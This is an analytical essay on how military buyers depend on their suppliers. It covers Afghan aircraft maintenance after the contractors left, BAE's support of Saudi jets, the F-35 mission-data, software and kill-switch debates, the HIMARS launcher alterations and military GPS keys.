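The Taliban's offensive came at the same time, and SIGAR attributed the fall in readiness to both. With little American air support left, Afghan units were asking for more air strikes and supply flights, and every aircraft type was flying at least 25 per cent beyond its recommended maintenance intervals. The AC-208 had more certified Afghan mechanics than posts at all three grades, while the Black Hawk had none at the upper two. Yet the AC-208 still lost almost a third of its readiness, compared with about half for the Black Hawk, so overuse and battle damage probably caused much of the decline, or else the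 certificates overstated what the mechanics could do. There were only ten AC-208s, however, so their fall amounts to about three aircraft.

General Sami Sadat, a senior Afghan commander, told SIGAR that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks were grounded "in a matter of months" and that nobody had a plan to repair them. Sadat had reason to blame the Americans, but his figure is consistent with the June readiness rate. The Black Hawk fleet lost half its readiness in about a month, a decline that took years for Iran's F-14s.

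Once the contractors began to leave and those who stayed concentrated on mentoring, Afghan mechanics unexpectedly came to work and classes more often and took responsibility for their own equipment. The training command thought this delayed the worst of the predicted decline. The improvement did not last for the Black Hawk, whose few remaining contractors soon had to return from teaching to repairs.

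### Repair at a distance

The Pentagon tried to keep up support from abroad. It gathered the remaining contractors in Kabul, and crews had to bring damaged aircraft there from all over the country. If a Special Mission Wing aircraft could not fly, Afghan mechanics went out and patched it up for a single flight to Kabul. Major repairs took place in other countries, and Afghan media counted 25 helicopters abroad for repair at the end of June. The Pentagon was also setting up a depot in a third country from which to fly in parts.

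After June, contractors could speak to their Afghan counterparts only by video or other remote links. Nobody seems to have measured how well this worked, and the government fell within weeks. An experienced engineer can help a competent mechanic trace a fault by video, but the Black Hawk had no certified Afghan mechanics above the basic grade, so hardly anyone could act on difficult advice.

The contractors had also run the computerised inventory, to which Afghans had little access because the Americans feared corruption. Former Afghan security officials told SIGAR that after the contractors left, their staff had almost no way to see what the depots held. Field units kept paper records that had never been connected to the system. A force in this position can run short of parts that it already has in storage.

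Washington was not using the contractors' departure as leverage over Kabul. It had promised the Taliban that the contractors would leave, and the Afghan government could do nothing to keep them.

President Ashraf Ghani's government did little to prepare. Ghani doubted that the Americans would leave, and an official close to him said that Ghani learned only in the last few months how much the forces depended on them. Another senior official had assumed that some contractors would stay. Taking the warning seriously would have had limited benefit, because a new mechanic needed more than the 14 months available to reach the intermediate course. The government could have hired foreign mechanics or kept more of its Mi-17s, but it had little money of its own for either.

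### Other causes of the Afghan collapse

The loss of aircraft maintenance weakened the whole army because the Taliban had cut so many roads that hundreds of outposts depended on flights for ammunition, food and medical evacuation. It was only one cause of the defeat in August 2021. In a 2022 interim evaluation, SIGAR named the decision to withdraw both troops and contractors as the most important single factor, mainly because it destroyed morale.

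American air strikes had already fallen from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020. Many soldiers had gone unpaid for months, and corrupt commanders skimmed money from food and fuel contracts. Ghani kept replacing security chiefs and appointed loyalists, often from the same ethnic group, while a few advisers without military experience ran operations from the palace. The government never produced a national security strategy for the period after the withdrawal. The Taliban took most districts through negotiated surrenders. They were also hunting pilots, and Reuters reported that they had assassinated at least seven off base. A fully serviceable air force might have held some cities for longer, but it probably would not have saved a government that so few soldiers were willing to die for.

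### Technicians who leave because of danger or misuse

Technicians can also leave because the work has become too dangerous, whatever their government wants. In an earlier audit, SIGAR asked commanders to plan for maintaining aircraft at places such as Shindand, in western Afghanistan, where poor security kept American contractors from working. David Barno, a retired general who commanded American forces in the country, told SIGAR that contractors could not have stayed in such a place without troops to protect them.

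Iraq had a similar problem with its F-16 fighters. Their manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, pulled its maintenance teams out of Balad air base in May 2021 after repeated rocket attacks. The militias firing the rockets could thus deprive Iraq of support that neither Washington nor Baghdad had decided to stop. In early 2018 press reports said that General Dynamics had suspended maintenance of the American-made M1 tanks it had built for Iraq, after some of them reached Iranian-backed militias. If the reports were right, Baghdad at least had a way to get that service back, by recovering the tanks.

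### Saudi Arabia and BAE Systems

Saudi Arabia has led a coalition against the Houthi movement in Yemen since 2015, and its air force has used British-supplied Tornado and Typhoon aircraft in the war. BAE Systems says in *Eurofighter Typhoon* that it has supported the Saudi air force for more than 55 years and keeps the force's fleet operationally ready. The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British group that opposes such sales, puts the company's staff in the kingdom at 6,500 and Typhoon deliveries at 72.

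BAE's employees carry out the deeper levels of maintenance on both types. The British government has been careful to distance its own people from the fighting. In March 2019 the Ministry of Defence told Parliament that six Royal Air Force personnel seconded to BAE were doing routine engineering and training for Saudi operational squadrons, but were not allowed to load weapons or prepare aircraft for operations in Yemen (Parallel Parliament, *Saudi Arabia*, 2019). In another answer the government said that British-contracted staff helped to store and issue weapons. These limits may matter for legal or moral responsibility, but they hardly reduce Saudi dependence on BAE, because the aircraft still need its mechanics to keep them fit to fly.

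A former BAE employee told the Channel 4 programme *Dispatches* in 2019 that if the Saudis had to manage without the company's staff, "in 7 to 14 days there wouldn't be a jet in the sky". CAAT cites this as evidence that Britain could have stopped the air war. Yahya Assiri, a former Saudi air force officer, said in the same programme that without the Typhoon, the Saudis would stop the war.

Taken literally, the employee's estimate is probably too short. An aircraft flying 40 hours a month flies about 19 hours in 14 days. The whole fleet would stop by then only if BAE's staff did work that every aircraft needs at least that often, which means flight-line work. If they did mostly workshop and depot work, the number of usable aircraft would fall over months. Afghanistan, with far less experienced mechanics and an enemy advancing, still had 39 per cent of its Black Hawks ready in the month when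 most of the contractors had gone. The comparison is rough, because a fast jet needs more upkeep than a transport helicopter and some contractors were still in Kabul. The Saudis could also have saved their flying hours for the most important missions or recruited mechanics elsewhere, as Iran did, and they had American F-15s, which did not depend on British support.

Losing BAE's staff would probably have sharply cut the number of British-made aircraft available for operations in Yemen within a few months, and the Saudis could not have trained replacements in that time. This more cautious claim is easier to accept, but it is also untested because Britain never withdrew the staff.

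### Germany's halt and Britain's refusal

Germany suspended arms exports to Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's Istanbul consulate in October 2018. Germany had sold the Saudis little directly, but DW's *Germany rebuffs UK over Saudi arms exports* explains that German firms made essential components for other countries' weapons, including the Typhoon and Tornado. Germany could therefore obstruct a British contract with Saudi Arabia.

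Germany's halt on arms exports to Saudi Arabia affected Britain first. On 7 February 2019 the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, wrote to his German counterpart, Heiko Maas, that British companies would be unable to fulfil several Saudi contracts, including Typhoon and Tornado work. Hunt asked Germany to exempt major joint European projects immediately and warned that it risked losing its credibility as a partner. The halt also held up licences for parts of the Meteor air-to-air missile. Maas refused and told reporters that future decisions would depend on how the conflict in Yemen developed (Osborne, 2019, *Germany refuses to bow to UK pressure to resume arms sales*). According to ANSA (2019), he wanted significant progress in the peace process before exports resumed.

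Germany had thus made a demand and offered to resume supply, which is more than the United States did in Afghanistan. But it controlled only some of the components, and the technicians and most of the support were British. The German halt did more visible damage to relations with Britain than to Saudi operations. The air war continued, with 106 coalition air strikes in one week of April 2020, according to Yemen Data Project figures cited by Declassified UK (2020). In the same month, a BAE cargo aircraft flew from the company's Typhoon factory in Lancashire to Taif, where BAE staff serviced Saudi Typhoons.

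Britain took the opposite course from the beginning. The Daily Maverick (2021) found that its armed forces sold spare parts to the Saudi air force while Khashoggi's fiancée was still searching for his body. Shephard Media's *Germany under fire for Saudi arms export ban* quotes Hunt as arguing that changing the commercial relationship "would reduce our influence" over efforts to end the war.

Hunt's argument has some merit, since a supplier that leaves loses its access to the buyer's commanders and can use the threat of leaving only once. But influence through access depends on persuasion, and Riyadh had little reason to fear a cutoff from a government that had publicly explained why it would not order one. In terms of the earlier calculation, a cutoff would have done great damage, but its probability was close to zero.

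Britain had other reasons not to withdraw its technicians. The Saudi contracts supported a large workforce and helped sustain the industry Britain needed for its own next fighter. Saudi Arabia was also considering buying 48 more Typhoons. Other customers were watching, and Hunt's warning to Germany about its credibility would have applied equally to Britain if it had withdrawn them.

The United States had a different reason for holding back in Afghanistan. It wanted the aircraft in the fight. It did penalise misconduct, but only by withholding small sums. Between August and November 2018 it withheld $582,306 over misuse of the Special Mission Wing's aircraft, when American taxpayers were paying for nearly all of the force's support. In early 2020, 48 per cent of the wing's flights still counted as misuse, and the share fell to 33 per cent that spring. After an Afghan army corps broke American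 human rights rules, the Pentagon withheld about $12,590 from the defence ministry's budget.

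## Software and mission data in the F-35, and the kill-switch dispute

The F-35 Lightning II is a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Like Iran's F-14s and Afghanistan's Black Hawks, it needs parts and technicians, but its operators also depend on software and data that pass through facilities in the United States. By March 2025 Lockheed had produced about 1,100 F-35s for 16 military services, according to Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025). Each cost about $85 million, or as much as $150 million with infrastructure and spare parts. In March 2025 a public dispute broke out over whether Washington could switch off the jets it had sold.

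### What an operator needs from the United States

A computer network called ALIS (Autonomic Logistics Information System) tracks the condition of each F-35, orders its parts and supports mission planning. The Pentagon is gradually replacing it with ODIN (Operational Data Integrated Network). Crews also use the network to load mission data before a flight and download sensor recordings afterwards (Trevithick and Rogoway, *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, 2025). But neither ALIS nor ODIN connects to the flight controls, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025). An operator that lost access could still fly its aircraft, though maintenance would become much harder.

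The network can also show the United States a good deal about foreign fleets. Davide Marzinotto, who commanded Italy's first F-35 wing, said in 2019 that he had to disclose when one of his jets needed a part from a warehouse abroad, but that he wanted to keep all other information inside Italy. Several countries have since built firewalls around some of their data.

Spare parts come from a shared pool. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes a worldwide network of manufacturers, repair depots and warehouses that serves all operators. In 2012 the programme decided that the US government would own any part not installed on an aircraft. On a plain reading, a spare in a European warehouse is American property until a mechanic fits it, unlike one bought through an ordinary American arms sale. If an operator seriously broke with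 Washington, holding the parts would probably matter more than owning them, but an operator that relies on the pool has less reason to build up its own stock.

The pool also makes it hard for a smaller supplier to cut off one customer. Countries that make F-35 parts deliver them to the common supply chain, which sends them wherever they are needed. Several governments gave this as a reason for resisting campaigns to stop their parts from reaching Israel, according to The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026). The United States is much better placed to exclude a customer because it runs the hub.

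Lockheed also has leverage, because it kept many of the rights to the technical data. Many of the electronic units are sealed for export-control reasons, and operators must send them to designated facilities for repair. Even the American armed forces lack some of the data, and GAO found that their mechanics could not repair significant corrosion without help from contractors. Washington can order a cutoff, and Lockheed holds much of the knowledge that any operator would need to keep its F-35s flying after one.

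New software releases correct faults and add weapons and other capabilities. The programme has struggled to produce them, which limits the immediate harm that withholding them would do. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office, found that the programme fielded no new combat capability in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. One release, due in March 2023, had gone through at least 13 versions instead of the planned three and was still not in service. Testers filed 17 deficiency reports against it in fiscal 2025 alone, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier software. An operator that lost access to new releases in October 2024 would have missed no new combat capability over the following year, though it might have missed some corrections.

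Mission data files, which let the F-35 recognise the threats in a particular region, go out of date faster. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted in The Aviationist, calls the file the aircraft's "electronic battle manual". The F-35 compares what its sensors detect with the file, so it can identify a target while emitting few signals. It also uses the file to plot the route on which it is hardest to detect.

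### From a new radar to the aircraft

In early 2022, American F-35s patrolling near Ukraine failed to identify an SA-20, a Russian-made air-defence system. Colonel Craig Andrle, whose wing had sent the jets, said that intelligence had already located an SA-20 there. The system may have been transmitting in a war-reserve mode, which operators save for wartime so that nobody can study it beforehand. The aircraft flagged the unknown object, and personnel updated the data and reloaded it. NATO aircraft could then recognise and locate the system, according to Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023).

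If the same thing happened to an Italian F-35, Italy would have to correct its file in Florida. The crew would download the recorded signal after landing, and analysts would compare it with other intelligence to work out what had produced it. Italian programmers at Eglin Air Force Base would then add the radar's characteristics to the file.

They would test the new file on the F-35's own electronic-warfare equipment, which the laboratory has set up on the ground. The director of the complex explains in Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* that simulators imitate enemy radar signals while a master computer runs the scenario, and the team watches a cockpit display to see how the aircraft would react. An Italian officer there said that more variables interact in an F-35 than in older aircraft, so the results are harder to predict. Adding a radar to the file without checking that the rest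 still worked would be risky.

The finished file would go back to Italy. Before a flight, ground crews load the data from a portable hard drive, according to Shephard Media's *USAF selects builder for second phase of F-35 reprogramming lab*. After the flight, pilots review their recordings and tell the programmers how well the file performed.

There seems to be no public figure for how long this takes a foreign operator. The US Air Force used to update older aircraft such as the F-15 every quarter. In 2023 the commander of its electronic-warfare wing set a goal of three hours for an update. Nine months later, after a first internal exercise, he told Breaking Defense that the wing was achieving it. His successor was still looking for tools to speed up the work in December 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*.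 Italy made its first file of its own about five years after it first arrived at Eglin in 2017, but it presumably spent most of that time learning how.

### Who staffs the laboratories

Foreign F-35 operators get their mission data from three laboratories in a US Air Force complex. The staff numbers come from the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex*.

| Laboratory | Operators it serves | Foreign staff | American staff |
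|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada and United Kingdom (ACURL) | Those three countries | 40 British, 20 Australian | 30 |
| Norway and Italy (NIRL) | Those two countries | 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian | 35 |
| XRL | All other foreign operators | None listed | 40 |

These figures predate some changes. Canada's first two officers have joined the British and Australians, according to King's *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team*. In April 2024 the three countries announced that they would run their laboratory as a squadron, according to Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership* (2024).

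Britain and Australia can therefore write files for their own missions with a mostly non-American team, and Italy has shown that it can produce its own. Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium, Poland, Japan and South Korea depend on the third laboratory, where the listed staff are all American. Some operators, including the Netherlands, have restricted others' access to parts of their reprogramming work.

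None of the supported countries may do the whole job at home. They pay all the costs, but US policy bars them from independent testing outside the continental United States and reserves certain functions for American citizens. If Washington shut the British and Australians out of Eglin, they would still have about 60 people who knew how to write a mission data file and perhaps copies of their latest work, but they would lose the equipment for testing it. They might build a replacement, but that would take time and require F-35 hardware and technical data that the United States could refuse to release.

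Changing the aircraft's own software is harder still. Britain was the only top-tier partner during development, and BAE Systems wrote parts of the source code, so Britain probably has more access to it than most buyers. The United States reportedly offered Japan some access in 2019. The Netherlands, a second-tier partner, is not known to have any direct access.

### What Israel negotiated

Israel is the only operator known to have negotiated broad technical independence. It is allowed to run its F-35s outside ALIS and ODIN, install software it has developed, and do its own depot-level maintenance. It also has a specially instrumented test aircraft for trying out its changes.

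Despite this exception, Israel still needs parts from abroad, although Trevithick and Rogoway think it has some additional source of them. The US Air Force also lists Israel among the countries that pay for the mission-data complex in Florida, so Israel may still use American help with its files. In a full cutoff, Israel could probably keep its software current for much longer than other operators, but it would eventually run short of engines and other components.

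Israel's agreement also shows that a foreign buyer's control of the software is technically possible, so the restrictions on other buyers depend at least partly on what Washington and Lockheed have agreed to allow.

### What a full cutoff would do

Nobody has yet seen what happens to an F-35 fleet after a cutoff. The United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019, before the Turkish air force had taken its jets home. Any timeline therefore combines some documented facts with a good deal of judgement. This one assumes that Washington stops parts, repairs, software, mission data and network access on the same day.

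| Time since cutoff | Documented | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Days | American units have found that the F-35 does not always need a connection to its support servers. | The jets fly with the software and mission data they already have. |
| Weeks | F-35s failed to recognise an SA-20 in an unfamiliar mode in 2022 until personnel updated their data. | In a war, the data goes stale and enemy air defences become more dangerous. In peacetime the loss is smaller. |
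| Months | Operators must send sealed electronics to designated facilities. American F-35s were mission capable only 44% of the time in fiscal 2025, with full support. | Shortages ground a growing share of the fleet, and mechanics strip some jets to keep others flying. |
| Years | Older F-35 engines need mid-life servicing. | The remaining jets keep their old weapons and sensors, and eventually the fleet is too small to be useful. |

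Analysts agree that a cutoff of American support would degrade the F-35, but they are vague about how fast. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, said in Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025) that a cutoff would "quickly" hobble the aircraft. She thought that without updates an F-35 could fly but would be much more likely to be shot down, and that without parts and American maintainers it would be hard to keep flying for long. Trevithick and Rogoway also expect a fast decline, but The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026) describes "a gradual erosion of capability". These accounts may differ less than they seem to, since none gives a number of days or months.

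One deployment suggests that a well-prepared squadron could keep flying for some months in peacetime. Before Andrle's wing sent 12 F-35s to Germany in February 2022, it picked jets that could fly for at least three months without major repairs. They flew from several European bases until May. But these were the aircraft in the best condition, and the squadron brought about 300 people and a pallet of spare parts that proved too bulky to move around easily. It could also draw on the whole American supply system.

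### How thin the margins are

That supply system has been doing badly, according to GAO's figures. The mission-capable rate is the share of time that aircraft can fly and perform at least one of their assigned missions. For the American F-35 fleet, it fell from 67 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 44 per cent in fiscal 2025. The fully mission-capable rate, for aircraft that can perform all their missions, fell from 38 to 25 per cent.

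Part of the latest drop came from new aircraft whose software was not ready. Of the 812 F-35s the American services had received by the end of September 2025, 158 had upgraded computers, known as Technology Refresh 3. DOT&E did not consider any of the 158 combat-capable. Even if all of them had been in service all year and had never counted as mission capable, excluding them would raise the rate for the remaining aircraft only to about 55 per cent. The true correction is smaller, since the jets arrived over time and some probably counted as capable of training missions.

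Shortages of parts, slow repairs and corrosion explain much of the rest. A 2025 Lockheed study found enough manufacturing capacity to meet demand for 95 per cent of F-35 parts, but too little for 48 parts. The cockpit canopy, which is in short supply, is among the main reasons aircraft cannot fly missions. The Pentagon also lacks complete records of how many spares it has bought and where they are.

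The F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft for all its operators, wants to raise the two rates to 80 and 65 per cent by 2030. It estimates that this will cost $13.7 billion more than the American services had planned to spend through fiscal 2031. Its officials told GAO that performance would probably get worse before it got better.

These figures are American, and foreign fleets may do better or worse. But foreign fleets draw on the same pool of spare parts, so they cannot count on a large reserve of the scarcest ones. In the earlier model of a fleet running down, spares lasted ten months before aircraft began to drop out of service. Spare F-35 canopies may run out almost immediately.

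The same model gives a rough estimate of how quickly a usable F-35 fleet could shrink without spare parts. A hypothetical European air force has 40 F-35s, of which 18 are usable, about the American rate. Each usable jet flies 150 hours a year, and its scarcest part lasts 600 hours on average. These numbers are invented, because the real lives of the critical parts are not public. With no spares, the usable force would halve in about 2.8 years, or in 11 months if a war tripled the flying. Mechanics could delay the decline by taking parts from the other 22 aircraft, unless those were grounded for lack of the same part.

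### The dispute of March 2025

Rumours of a kill switch, a built-in function that would let the United States disable an exported F-35 on command, had circulated for years. They resurfaced in early March 2025, when the Trump administration paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. Newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain asked whether Washington could do something similar to their countries' air forces.

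The most specific claim came from Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at Hensoldt, a German maker of military sensors. He told the newspaper Bild that the F-35's kill switch was "more than just a rumor". But he added that it would be much easier to ground the aircraft through the mission planning system, according to SOFX's *Europe urged to reconsider F-35 purchase from US over kill switch fears*.

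Schranzhofer does not seem to have published any evidence for a switch, and his firm supplies radar technology for the rival Eurofighter. His point about mission planning is easier to defend, because an F-35 without current mission data is much less useful in a war, though losing the planning system would not necessarily stop the aircraft from taking off. Trevithick and Rogoway consider whether the United States could go further and send something harmful through ALIS or ODIN. They are not sure it is feasible, and they note that it would breach the contract and could endanger other countries' F-35s.

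Officials quickly disputed the kill-switch claim. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said on 5 March that there was "no indication" that the United States could ground the jets, and that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft". Two days later the Swiss defence department said that nobody could remotely control or block an F-35A. Lockheed Martin emailed journalists copies of both statements. On 18 March the programme office said "There is no kill switch", as the company's *There Is No Kill Switch* records.

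These statements differ in strength. Vansina reported a lack of evidence. The Swiss made a flat technical claim, but it is unclear how they could have checked it. The Swiss newspaper NZZ (2021) had reported that Switzerland did not fully inspect fighter jets for hidden functions, and that the hardware and software were so complex that outsiders could hardly do so. The programme office knows the aircraft best, but it has the strongest reason to reassure customers. When journalists asked how the United States could disconnect a country from the programme, the office replied with general remarks about partnership.

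An outsider cannot prove that the F-35's more than eight million lines of code contain no hidden command. Pentagon testers carried out only three of the nine cybersecurity tests planned for fiscal 2025, and they found new weaknesses. An attacker might use a weakness in a similar way to a deliberate switch, though the two are different. The suspicion was not absurd, because suppliers have built hidden locks into other kinds of equipment, but nobody has produced evidence of one in the F-35. A secret switch would also put American jets at great risk, since an enemy that discovered it might be able to use it against them.

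The Swiss statement, which Lockheed Martin reprinted as *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*, was more candid about ordinary dependence. It said that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence, but that it could be completely independent only if it developed whole systems and their components itself, which the statement called neither realistic nor economically sensible. In OPB's *The F-35 could be a casualty of Trump's soured relations with Europe* (2025), the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia said that the rumours probably reflected a lack of trust even if the kill switch was a myth.

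### Would a wartime cutoff matter?

Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, accepts that F-35 buyers depend on the United States. In RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*, he calls the absence of a kill switch "only partial comfort" because the United States could quickly reduce an F-35 fleet's effectiveness, and eventually make it unviable, by withholding parts, updates and maintenance.

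But he argues that if Washington cut off an ally fighting for its survival, it would be trying to stop that ally from defending itself, which goes further than staying out of the war. Nearly all European members of NATO also rely on American forces to suppress enemy air defences, run command networks, jam radars from the air and resupply munitions. Losing all this support would be a far bigger problem for a government than losing support for its F-35s.

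In terms of the earlier calculation, Bronk is arguing that the F-35 adds little to L, the loss a buyer expects from a cutoff, because the same break with Washington would deprive the buyer of so much else. He concludes that Europe should first build the capabilities that only American forces now provide, and should keep buying American equipment where it has no good alternative. He includes the F-35, because NATO would depend on it to destroy Russian air defences. He also thinks Russia would be most likely to attack when American forces were busy with China. In that case Washington would probably still be willing to supply parts and data, and Europe would need every F-35 it had.

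This argument is strong for a war with Russia but weaker for a peacetime dispute. During a disagreement over trade, the United States could delay a mission data file or hold back repaired components without otherwise changing the alliance. The buyer would lose some readiness but keep American protection. Such a limited threat would be more credible than a threat of total cutoff, and easier to deny. There is no public evidence that Washington has made such a threat over the F-35.

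The argument also applies poorly to a dispute with the United States itself. Trump repeatedly refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, which flies the F-35. No fighter would let Denmark defeat the United States, but flying a different one would leave Washington with one less thing to withhold.

Bronk estimated that Britain would also need a decade and vast investment to create a credible force without the F-35. In The Telegraph's *If there is a ‘kill switch’ in the F-35* (2025), he said much the same about independence from the Americans in general, and added that buying different jets alone would not achieve it.

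### "Jailbreaking" the F-35

In February 2026, the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested another way to cope if the United States withheld software updates. He said on a Dutch podcast that you could jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone. He introduced the remark with "I'm going to say something I should never say" and refused to elaborate.

Jailbreaking a phone means removing the manufacturer's restrictions so that the owner can install unapproved software. It is unclear whether Tuinman knew of a tested method, was repeating someone else's speculation, or was speaking loosely. The Netherlands had reason to think about the problem because the F-35 is now its only fighter.

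Changing the F-35's software without the developer's approval would be very difficult. Modern military computers normally run only programs that carry the authorised developer's cryptographic signature. The details of the F-35's protection are secret, but The Aviationist assumes that it is at least this strict. If so, Dutch engineers would need the signing keys or a way around the check, as well as the tools to build the software and test it with the rest of the aircraft. They might work out how a piece of code functions and still be unable to change it safely.

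Governments that jailbroke the F-35's software could fix some faults and perhaps connect European weapons without American permission. They would still have no source of current mission data unless they also replaced the laboratory in Florida. They would also still need parts such as canopies, and repairs to sealed electronic units. Europe has final assembly lines for the aircraft and its engine, but these depend on components from across the Atlantic. Trevithick (2026) notes in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* that the attempt itself could provoke a cutoff of parts, if one had not already begun. A government would probably try it only if it had already lost most American support.

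Tuinman made two other points that received less attention. According to TechSpot, he called the F-35 a shared product and said the Americans needed British Rolls-Royce engines for it. He was slightly wrong about the engines, because the main engine is American and Rolls-Royce supplies the lift system for the version that lands vertically. But he was right that the dependence is mutual. European governments could disrupt American production by withholding components, though this would also reduce the shared supply of parts for their own jets. He also said that even without updates, the F-35 would still be better than other fighters. If he is right, the Netherlands might sensibly accept the risk of a cutoff.

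### What governments then bought

Portugal and Canada were the first to say publicly that they were reconsidering the F-35. Portugal had not committed to a new fighter, so it lost nothing by considering other aircraft. According to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch*, Portugal's defence minister and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, both referred to the changed political situation, and neither mentioned a kill switch.

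Spain, which had no F-35s to replace, went further. Its defence ministry said in August 2025 that it would rely on the Eurofighter and, later, on the Future Combat Air System, a fighter that France, Germany and Spain were developing together. That choice was also risky, and by June 2026 Defense News was reporting the demise of the joint fighter and listing more F-35s among Germany's options.

Germany has kept its order for 35 F-35s. It bought them to carry American nuclear bombs as part of NATO's deterrent, and Bronk points out that this mission would depend entirely on the United States whichever aircraft Germany used. Wolfgang Ischinger, the former head of the Munich Security Conference, told Bild in March 2025 that Germany might consider cancelling the order if Washington were to restrict the jets, but the government did not adopt the idea. Janes, a defence publisher, expects the first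 aircraft to reach their German base in the third quarter of 2027.

The Netherlands and Norway, which already flew the F-35, publicly defended it in March 2025. In October 2025, while Denmark's dispute with Trump over Greenland was unresolved, the Danish government announced that it would buy 16 more F-35s, for a total of 43. Denmark already had the bases, crews and training for the F-35, and would have had to pay for all of these again to add a second type of fighter. The decision suggests that even a government with a concrete reason to fear American pressure may prefer to deepen its dependence rather than run two fleets.

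Switzerland's main dispute with the United States was about price. In 2022 it signed for 36 F-35As, and the government told the public that the price was fixed at about 6 billion Swiss francs. In 2025 the United States denied this and asked for more. Swiss officials thought this could add as much as 1.3 billion francs, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Switzerland reviews Lockheed Martin F-35 fighter jet procurement*. Talks that summer did not change the US position. In September 2026 a parliamentary oversight committee, the GPK-N, concluded that Switzerland had negotiated a fixed-price clause, but not the overall fixed price that the government had announced.

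The Swiss government nevertheless decided to keep the aircraft, according to *Air2030*, a draft press release from the defence department (VBS). Other ministers had doubts about buying more. The justice department (EJPD) argued against rushing into another F-35 purchase before the outcome of the first was known, and preferred to spend the money on defences against drones and cyberattacks. Its objections were based on cost and the most likely threats, not on fear of a cutoff.

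Canada has taken the longest to decide. In March 2025 it had a contract for its first 16 F-35s and had planned to buy 88 in all. The defence minister's press secretary said that Canada was not cancelling but needed "to do our homework given the changing environment". Canada was in a trade dispute with the United States, and Trump had said he wanted it to become part of the United States. The review was still open in February 2026, and later that year National Security Journal reported that Canada remained committed to only 16 jets while the Swedish company Saab competed for the rest. Two Canadian officers had meanwhile started writing mission data for Canada's F-35s at the laboratory in Florida.

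## Locks and expiring keys built into equipment

Suppliers build some restrictions into equipment before delivery. The simplest is a fixed limit, which blocks some function from the day of delivery. Other equipment needs a cryptographic key that expires unless the supplier renews it. A hidden function, such as a kill switch, stays dormant in the software or chips until a trigger such as a radio signal or a date activates it. Nobody has shown that the F-35 contains a kill switch.

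| Design | What the supplier must do | Can the buyer detect it? | How quickly it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Alter the equipment before delivery | Usually, if the buyer can try the blocked function | From delivery |
| Renewable key | Keep issuing keys, and stop in order to cut the buyer off | Yes, the buyer has to load the keys | When the buyer's last valid key expires |
| Hidden function | Build it in, keep it secret, then send a signal or wait for a set condition | Not reliably | Almost at once when triggered |

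### The HIMARS launchers sent to Ukraine

In 2022 the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. Ukraine also wanted ATACMS, a ballistic missile that the same launcher can fire nearly 200 miles. American officials refused because they feared Ukraine would use it to strike deep inside Russia.

On 5 December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly altered Ukraine's HIMARS launchers so that they could not fire long-range missiles into Russia. US officials said this reduced the risk of a wider war with Moscow, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2022). The change blocked every variant of the long-range ATACMS missile, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*.

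It is unclear how the alteration worked. A Ukrainian military official told Task & Purpose that he doubted, for technical reasons, that anyone could make a HIMARS unable to launch ATACMS. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, suggested that the United States might instead have restricted the shorter-range rockets so that they could not hit targets inside Russia.

Ukraine could not have tested for the alteration by firing an ATACMS, because it had none. The alteration therefore added little to Washington's refusal to send the missiles, and would have mattered mainly if another country had supplied some without American consent. Ukraine fired its first ATACMS in October 2023, after Washington agreed to send them. Either the Americans had reversed the alteration by then, or Ukraine used other launchers, or the original report was wrong in some respect.

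A fixed limit gives the supplier control without the need for a threat. If the report was right, Washington did not have to persuade Ukraine to hold back, because the launcher could not do what Washington feared. But unlike satellite speed limits, which a network operator can change remotely, a fixed limit cannot be adjusted in response to the buyer's behaviour, so the supplier can bargain only by offering to remove it.

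### Keys for the military GPS signal

GPS satellites broadcast open signals that anyone can use and encrypted signals for the United States and the allied forces it authorises. The US Code's *Global Positioning System* section makes the Secretary of Defense responsible for operating the system for military purposes.

A receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive. Each satellite transmits a known sequence of digits. The receiver generates the same sequence and measures how far the arriving copy lags behind its own. If the lag is Δt and the speed of light is c, the distance to the satellite is

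d = c × Δt

An error of a tenth of a microsecond in the lag makes the calculated distance wrong by about 30 metres. The receiver can use signals from four satellites to work out its position and correct its own clock.

The sequence in the encrypted signal depends on a secret key. A receiver without the current key cannot generate a matching sequence to compare with the signal that arrives. For the same reason, an enemy without the key cannot easily forge a signal to mislead the receiver. An ally that uses this protection against Russian forgeries therefore depends on Washington for the key.

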